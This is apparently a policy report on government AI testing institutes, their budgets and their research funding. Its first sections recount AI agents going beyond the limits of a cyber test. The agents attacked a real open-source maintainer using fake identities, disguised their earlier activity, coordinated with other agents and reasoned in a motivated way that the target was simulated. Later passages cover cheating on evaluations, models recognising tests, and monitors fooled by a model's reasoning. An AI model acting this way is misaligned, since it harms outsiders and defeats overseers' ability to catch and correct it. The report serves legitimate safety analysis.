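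According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself considered the behaviour severe.

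Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that attentive people, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

DSIT created the institute to "minimise surprise", but the institute now reported behaviour of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had already reported in April that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had worked out which organisation was running the test. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published its finding that frontier models cheated in its cyber evaluations. These findings gave it good reason to expect agents to overstep their limits, though perhaps not to deceive strangers.

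### How the test allowed it

The agents used internet access that testers had given them for downloading tools. They did not break out of their sandboxes. To measure the models' full ability, testers had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were standard in the institute's cyber tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

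Mistakes in the tasks made the problem worse. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the rules. But agents also went beyond the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well would clearly need such an instruction.

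The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also searched about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour.

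The institute promised extra checks that tasks were set up correctly, but some errors still get through. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start when the institute tested the model on its hardest cyber range, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That error affected a score rather than a member of the public, but it suggests that containment should not depend on testers setting up every task correctly.

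### Why 10 in 122 is not a general rate

Agents overstepped their limits in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models never did, but they had only about nine runs each (44 in total), and nine runs without a violation are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the 19 actions were not 19 separate decisions to break the rules.

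These figures are even less informative about ordinary customers, who use models with the filters on and rarely ask for a cyberattack. The test may differ less from real use of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation for defensive security work. iTnews notes that Mythos 5 ships without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. An invited security company could therefore use the model under conditions closer to the test's than most customers could.

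### Did the model know that its targets were real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, the incident was mainly a misunderstanding. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for the institute, tested this explanation.

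On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

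After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed out that the maintainer used AI coding tools, although many human programmers do. In some answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, though the date was correct. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so Järviniemi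 and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task.

The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap. The study also relies heavily on what models say about themselves.

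Anthropic changed its view on the same issue. In July it had described three incidents in its own cyber evaluations as closer to operational failures, because the models had said that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what a model said it believed. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so badly in the middle of a task.

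Nobody has established why. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports it, but they lacked access to the training process. Anthropic, which had that access, found no single cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in its reward-based training, but these did not become more common as training went on. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which the rewards directly teach biased reasoning.

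### Newer models in simulation

The institute then tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had not yet released, would behave the same way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which were simulated hacking challenges. In these challenges, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real person was at risk. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

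GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The October study by Järviniemi and colleagues used the same kind of test on eight models:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
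| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so these rates are useful mainly for comparing models.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack in early testing, the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Even so, few companies would accept an agent that attacked strangers in 8% of runs after being clearly told not to.

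GPT-6 Astra also asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those scenarios, which the two older OpenAI models never did. It always got the same automated reply, telling it to continue and use its best judgement, so asking gave no protection because the request could not be refused. The model treated the reply as permission in 44% of runs.

The models' suspicions make the results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the October runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, which may have made them look safer than they are.

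Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in 99% of runs and attacked in none of them. Its observed attack rate of 0.3% would then mean that it attacked in 30% of the remaining runs. In its own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The tests were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but the table does not establish that Anthropic has fixed the problem.

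OpenAI's own testing ranked its models in the opposite order. In an evaluation it built based on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both sets of results may be right, because the scenarios differed. In a later note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

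### Different failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, also during a cyber evaluation. Unlike the institute's agents, they found their own way out of containment. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents re-created the board by another method after OpenAI deleted it.

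Anthropic's incidents began with a human configuration error that left internet access on in evaluations built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no access. In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name resembled that of the fictional target. In another, an internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. This may have been luck, since the model usually kept going when Anthropic reran the episode.

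Anthropic found no attempt by these agents to coordinate or conceal evidence. But at the institute, one agent left instructions for others, and the agent that had submitted the malicious code edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it.

### Three explanations

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Machine-learning systems have long found ways to achieve a goal that their designers did not intend, and here the designers had also removed the filters and left internet access on. The effect of one clarifying sentence on GPT-6 Astra supports her view. The behaviour of Mythos 5 fits it less well. When asked, the model usually recognised that the attack was outside the test's limits, but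 it carried on. It also deceived a volunteer programmer, which was not part of the institute's request to attack a simulated network.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, believes the problem may be hard to fix. He said developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such behaviour and still cannot. The range of developers affected supports his view. Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents with models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and six of the eight models in their simulations attempted the attack at least once. But attempt rates ranged from 60% to zero, which suggests that training matters a great deal. How hard the problem is to fix depends largely on whether the newest Anthropic models behave better or are just better at recognising tests. Hobbhahn says the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour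 is inevitable.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents had different causes but the same failure: nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. The institute's agents were active for three days before anyone noticed, and staff then needed about an hour to stop them. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But some of its other new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

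These explanations are compatible, because Mitchell mainly explains how the agents got the opportunity, Hobbhahn why they took it, and Martin why nobody stopped them sooner. For the institute, Martin's remedy is the most urgent because it works whatever the cause. It is less useful to a company that runs thousands of agents on ordinary work, because a monitor there may not know which actions the customer has authorised. That company also needs agents that stay within their limits on their own.

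### The case for public testing after the incident

The incident is weaker evidence of the need for a public evaluator than it may appear. Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, five days before the institute published its report, and OpenAI had already disclosed its own. Another testing organisation announced further cases on the day of the institute's report, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The public would therefore have learned that agents can attack outsiders even without the institute. The July runs also came too late to provide a warning before release, since Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June.

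The simulations that followed are better evidence. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The institute built such difficult situations for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model attacked frequently, despite its perfect score in OpenAI's own test. A private evaluator with enough access could have done the same, so this supports independent testing more than it supports government testing.

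The earlier formula for the value of a test left out the harm that testing can cause. If each test had a 1% chance of causing £500 million of damage, the expected damage would be £5 million, as much as the test cost in that example. This would not outweigh the benefit of finding a serious danger, but it is too much for a test that repeats what the developer has already done. In September the institute avoided this risk by simulating the internet, which made its testing somewhat less realistic.

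The institute investigated its own failure, working closely with the company whose model was involved. To its credit, it published details that reflected badly on itself, but a developer that did the same would still face questions about its independence. The institute is sharing its records of the incident with METR for an outside review.

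## Do government institutes learn what others would not?

METR, the private evaluator receiving the UK institute's records of the July incident, has also worked inside Anthropic with the company's own data. To justify its budget, a public institute therefore needs access, knowledge or influence that private evaluators lack, not just independence from developers.

### What the UK institute can see

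The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for it in October 2026 but did not specify over how many years. If the government spread the money over three years, the annual budget would rise by about 60%, to £106 million.

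Despite its funding, the institute can test models before release only because developers let it, and no British law requires them to. If a developer stopped cooperating, the institute would have to wait for the public release like everyone else, and could then usually test the model only with its filters switched on. Even a cooperative developer can decide which version to provide and how long the testers may keep it.

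The institute also says that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches and that this lets it support their safety decisions. But its researchers could not examine how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.

METR saw more than that on at least one subject, but its access also depended on the company. On 30 November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and asked whether the leading companies would follow the government's principles for AI safety. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried too and wanted governments to intervene. He suggested that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks. This is still a proposal, and so far the government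 has only asked companies to be transparent.

The institute's advantage in expertise is clearer, because it works inside the government alongside people who know how attackers behave and what they find difficult. A recent interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Other senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they know where a developer's tests are likely to be weak, though they may also share their former employers' blind spots.

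### What developers have fixed

The best evidence that an institute learned something useful is a fault that a developer missed and then fixed after the institute pointed it out. There are a few documented cases.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The centre's testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent through text it reads, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

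OpenAI also credited the UK institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. Some led to software fixes, and others to more training for the filters. In the same month, Anthropic said the government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests that worked on a wide range of questions. It redesigned part of its safeguards in response, instead of blocking only that disguise.

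These cases are good evidence that the testers were competent. The attack on ChatGPT Agent is the most impressive, because it required ordinary hacking skills as well as knowledge of AI, and the developer had looked at the same flaws and dismissed them. The cases are weaker evidence that only a government could have done the work, since private security firms also find ways around safeguards, and companies pay them to do so. The accounts also come from the developers, who had a reason to publicise the reports they acted on, and nobody has published a list of the reports they ignored.

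Fixing safeguards also has little to do with predicting what the next model will be able to do. It makes current models safer, which is valuable, but the UK institute's founders wanted to prevent surprises.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's most prominent warning so far is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which its two directors sent on a Sunday and Burnham read from in Parliament the next day. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes its main points:

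- AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is accelerating development.
- The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".
- There is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.
- Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

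In the passages Burnham read out, the directors added that nobody knows how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute's doubling times for cyber tasks were among the evidence behind the warning.

People who followed the subject already knew most of this. The institute had published those figures months before, and METR had reported on the acceleration at Anthropic in early November. The letter mattered because of who received it. Within a day Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also called for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from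 people who would misuse it. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The letter does not account for all of that. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, whose presidency it takes over next year. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors sent their letter. The Department for Work and Pensions had also just suffered a serious cyberattack, which he said AI tools had enabled, and in Byrne's transcript he cites a surge in AI-assisted attacks in November. But he told MPs that his intervention had come partly from the institute. A private evaluator would probably have found it harder to get a prime minister to read its conclusions aloud.

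Similarly, after two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest hacking test, the NCSC warned that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for every organisation. The NCSC, whose job is to defend the country's networks, had reason to trust the result because another part of the government had produced it.

The directors' last point is the most awkward for their own institute, because they were in effect telling the prime minister that a body founded to minimise surprise might not foresee the most important one. This is partly because the institute's access is limited. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the first signs will appear in companies' internal models and research records, while the institute mostly tests models that are nearly ready for release. Suppose it receives a model four months after the developer's staff began using it. If time horizons double every 4.7 months,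 the developer may by then have an internal model that can handle tasks about 80% longer than the tested model can.

### Classified tests in the United States

The US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

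In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, and found that agents built on its most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. The finding suited the government politically, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so a sceptic could repeat the tests.

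The government's main testing effort has meanwhile moved towards the intelligence agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and officials completed the testing framework that it called for by early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It covers only hacking, and developers can decline to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, explains how it works:

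1. A small group of national-security officials develops classified tests of a model's hacking ability and sets a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model has passed the threshold. If so, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days.
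4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before wider release.

There are good reasons to keep much of this secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or to fail, and one that knew the threshold could aim to finish just below it. The tests may also contain software flaws that the NSA knows about and foreign governments don't. Criminals could use a precise published result to choose which model to steal or pay for. An early warning is most useful to a power company if attackers don't get it on the same day.

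The case against starts with the NSA's director, who helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Mistakes are likely, because even the UK institute has set up several of its tests wrongly, which outsiders know because the institute published the errors. The NSA's testers may be more careful, but similar errors in a classified test could last for years.

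The reasons for secrecy also don't apply to how the government chooses trusted partners, for which it has no public criteria. It could explain what a hospital group or a bank must do to qualify without revealing any test questions. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and without public criteria, a company that isn't chosen can't tell whether it had poor security or lacked the right connections.

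Liu proposes publishing those criteria and having research centres such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluation standards, with the agencies still making the final decision. These centres already do classified work for the government, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The check would add some time and cost, but it seems a sensible compromise because it provides a second opinion without disclosing the tests. That opinion would also be classified, so it wouldn't add to what the public knows.

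### Would compulsory testing help?

Some American proposals go further and would require the US centre to evaluate each model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a weakness in one of them. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

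This is worse because releases tend to cluster. Suppose that five developers each submit four models a year, and that a team of eight needs four weeks to test one. Two teams working 46 weeks a year could do the 80 weeks of testing if the models arrived at even intervals. But if four developers submit models in the same week and the deadline is 30 days, two of those models will be released untested. Testing all four on time would take four teams, which at $300,000 a person would cost $9.6 million a year, nearly the centre's entire budget.

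The proposal assumes that private assessors would do the work, and their industry would have to start from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be quicker and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for now, because a private assessor with so few possible clients has a strong reason not to upset any of them.

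The European Union has gone furthest in giving testers legal powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. These companies must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

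A developer can stop sending models to the UK institute after a dispute, but it can't refuse the AI Office access and keep selling in Europe. That is the main advantage of a legal power, and the office may rarely need to use it. But the power applies chiefly to models that companies put on the European market. It is less help with models that a company in California uses only for its own research, and the directors of the UK institute expect danger signs to appear first in this kind of internal use. A right to see source code is also of little use without people who know what to look for. And a company that fears a fine may answer only what it is asked, while an engineer who trusts the testers might also mention what worries her.

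Britain could try to keep the institute's informal relationships while adding a legal duty to provide access that applies if a developer refuses. Amodei's plan for American legislation would also make access compulsory, so at least one leading developer has accepted the principle.

### What institutes have learned from one another

Members of the international network have mostly learned about testing methods from their joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on languages other than English, and on whether it made up facts that were missing from a text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise, which the UK AISI published in July 2025, was also meant to improve methods, this time for testing agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud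 or carry out cyberattacks.

Agreeing on test methods addresses a real problem, though it may seem a modest result for an international network. Judging by the UK institute's own results, two governments that chose different token limits could test the same model honestly and get time horizons that differ by a factor of seven. A developer could then quote whichever figure it preferred. Agreed methods would prevent that, but they would also make it more likely that every institute misses the same thing.

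### Secrecy, goodwill and political direction

An institute can reduce surprise for ministers without reducing it for anyone else. The UK institute publishes only some of its findings, sometimes late. It and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before release but published their report on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the launch. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model in the first week would not have had the report. Even the November letter was a private briefing until Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and a prime minister who disliked its message might have kept it private.

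A short delay is often reasonable, especially if a developer needs time to repair a flaw. An indefinite delay defeats the purpose unless officials use what they know to protect the public. The US government may be doing this, but nobody outside it can check, and the public can't prepare for dangers it doesn't know about.

Dependence on developers' goodwill has done less visible damage than one might expect. The UK institute published its study of cheating and its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulation, both of which reflected badly on the developers. An institute afraid of losing access would probably have withheld them. However, readers see only the findings the institute chose to publish, so they can't tell whether it softened or dropped others.

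The government's ties to AI companies are also growing. In May 2026 the UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing and safeguards. In October HM Treasury announced that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither arrangement is improper, and a lab working on biological threats needs good models. But £200 million equals three years of the AISI's basic funding, and ministers who have accepted that much help may be less keen to see a critical report about the companies providing it.

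Political direction is the more serious worry in the United States. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the US centre's staff to report to it informally. According to ABC News, critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

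There is no documented case of the White House changing a result. The centre had stopped publishing by August, apparently before the new reporting line began, so the new line probably didn't cause the stop. But the centre has no permanent head, and its last two directors lasted days and months respectively, so it is badly placed to resist pressure if it comes. If it were still publishing its methods and scores, outsiders might notice a changed result.

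Failing to publish results therefore seems the worst of the three problems, because it hides the other two. An institute that depends on developers and reports to politicians can still be useful if outsiders can compare its findings with METR's or with what happens after release. A public register of tests, like those for clinical trials, would be a cheap safeguard. The institute would record the developer, subject and date before each test began, and disclose the entry after the model's release. Even if it kept some results confidential, everyone could see how many.

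### What would show that an institute is worth its cost

If a serious AI disaster would cost £10 billion, as in the earlier example, the UK institute would cover its £66 million annual cost by preventing one every 150 years. But nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen, so to be convincing, the institute's record would have to consist of things people can count.

The most direct measure is how many faults the institute finds that the developer had missed. Before each test, the developer would give a third party a sealed list of the faults it already knew about, and the institute would add its own list when it finished. Suppose the developer has found a faults, the institute has found b, and m appear on both lists. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, and it gives an estimate of the total number of faults:

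N = a·b/m

If the developer found 40 faults and the institute found 20, 10 of which the developer had also found, there are probably about 80 in all. The institute has added 10 to the developer's list, and about 30 remain to be found. If the developer had already found 18 of the institute's 20, the estimated total is only 44, and the institute has added two. In that case, either the model has few faults left or the two teams are looking in the same places.

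The formula can't distinguish between those explanations because it assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams use the same prompts and tools, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. A third list, from a private evaluator with different methods, would help show which explanation is right. It would also show whether a government institute finds things that a private one doesn't, which is still unresolved.

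Finding a fault is only useful if somebody acts on it. The institute should publish how many serious faults it reported, how many the developer fixed before release, and how many remained when it tested again. Rejected reports are as informative as accepted ones. If a company ignored half of the reports and nothing bad happened, the institute may be raising too many false alarms. If the ignored faults later caused trouble, ministers would have a strong argument for giving the institute legal powers.

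Surprise is harder to measure, but an independent panel could do it by listing each year the ten AI developments that most affected public safety, then looking up when the institute first warned ministers of each one and when it first warned the public. The panel would also have to count warnings of things that never happened, or the institute could get a perfect score by warning about everything. The UK institute would earn partial credit for the attacks of July 2026, because it had warned about cheating but not about agents deceiving strangers. The acceleration of AI research would be harder to score, because METR measured it first but the institute persuaded the prime minister to take it seriously.

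## The research that institutes fund to make AI more predictable

An early warning gives ministers time to prepare, but it doesn't make the next model easier to predict. For example, the UK institute's finding that frontier models cheat let developers try to train out the habit, but it didn't show why training produces cheating or whether a later model would do something worse.

A government that wants fewer surprises from AI has a reason to fund research as well as tests. In March 2025, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* argued that AI's abilities were improving faster than the available protections, and that the institute should fund work to improve those protections in addition to measuring the risks.

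AISI wants two kinds of research on models that might act against their operators' wishes. "Control" research assumes that a model may try to do harm and looks for ways to stop it, such as monitors and human auditors, which would limit the harm from unexpected behavior. Alignment research tries to produce models that don't make the attempt, which could make such behavior less likely. AISI wants both because it thinks control will stop working reliably once models are so capable that human auditors can't judge their work.

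### The British programmes

| Programme | Opened | Money | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | October 2024 | £4m at first, £8.5m planned | £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15m, later £27m | £1m |

The systemic safety grants mostly fund research on the settings where people use AI. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explained that the risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around the models as well as the models themselves. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the government ran the scheme with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK.

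More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the chosen projects. Judging by their titles, roughly five mainly concern how AI systems make decisions or how agents behave. Researchers at Edinburgh, for example, are studying agents in competitive and cooperative games, partly out of concern that agents might learn to collude without being designed to. Most of the other projects cover subjects such as training for workers, privacy and the use of AI in hospitals. These are more likely to help society cope with unpredictable models than to make the models predictable.

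The Challenge Fund is closer to the institute's own work. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government invited academics and non-profits anywhere in the world to propose research on misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems. It gave priority to projects that would not go ahead without the grant.

The Alignment Project is the largest of the three and the most relevant to predictability. Its first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Computer Weekly's *International AI Alignment effort tackles unpredictability* described the original £15m as government funding, while the institute credits the whole coalition, so it is unclear how much was public money.

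In February 2026 new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's institute, helped raise the total to £27m. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. Grants started at £50,000 and averaged about £450,000.

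A second round was due to open in summer 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. This is a weakness, because a university can't easily keep a research team together while it waits to hear whether there will be another round.

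### What the researchers are trying to find out

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford University, are studying whether a developer can predict what kind of model a training run will produce. Many different sets of weights can perform about equally well in training, and developers can't easily predict which kind they will get. One model might solve programming problems properly, while another exploits faults in the tests.

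The Stanford team will test a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary training is a bit like a ball rolling downhill until friction stops it in a valley. The new method is more like a ball without friction, which keeps moving and spends more time in some regions than in others. Its designers can use a known probability distribution to describe where the ball is likely to be. If 90% of that distribution covered honest solutions and 10% covered cheating ones, a developer would know the odds before training and could try to change them.

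That example assumes that someone can tell which regions contain the cheating solutions, which may be harder than working out the odds. The researchers also have to show that the method works at a useful scale and can be used to steer training towards aligned solutions. AISI's announcement described a plan and reported no results.

AISI also wants research on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, that could rule out harmful patterns in a model's remaining errors. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 pieces of code and gets 1% of them wrong, and that 100 of the pieces belong to the software that monitors the model. If the errors are random, it will probably get about one of those 100 wrong. But it could get exactly those 100 wrong, and its score would still be 99%.

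One of the Alignment Project's grants went to a related effort to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. The system also tracks the source and trustworthiness of its training data to help it separate facts from opinions.

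Readable reasoning isn't enough, because models in the institute's study of cheating often left the cheating out of what they wrote. LawZero's design might do better because one part must put its argument in writing for another part to check. But a readable argument can still be misleading, so the design depends on how good the checker is. AISI again reported the aims and method but no findings.

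Mathematical proof, or formal verification, can give more definite answers about narrower systems. University of Oxford (2025) describes a project by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker on AI that automates business processes. They plan to represent a process as a set of steps with probabilities and analyse it with the verification tool PRISM.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to approve invoices. Each time the system looks at an invoice, there is a 90% chance that it makes the right decision, a 1% chance that it makes the wrong one, and a 9% chance that it sends the invoice back for another look. The chance that it eventually gets the invoice wrong is

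0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90)

or about 1.1%. People can do this sum by hand, but a real process may have thousands of steps and loops, and that is where a tool is useful. The answer is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. If the system actually makes the wrong decision 2% of the time and the right one 89% of the time, the eventual error rate doubles to 2.2%, and the calculation would give no sign that anything was wrong.

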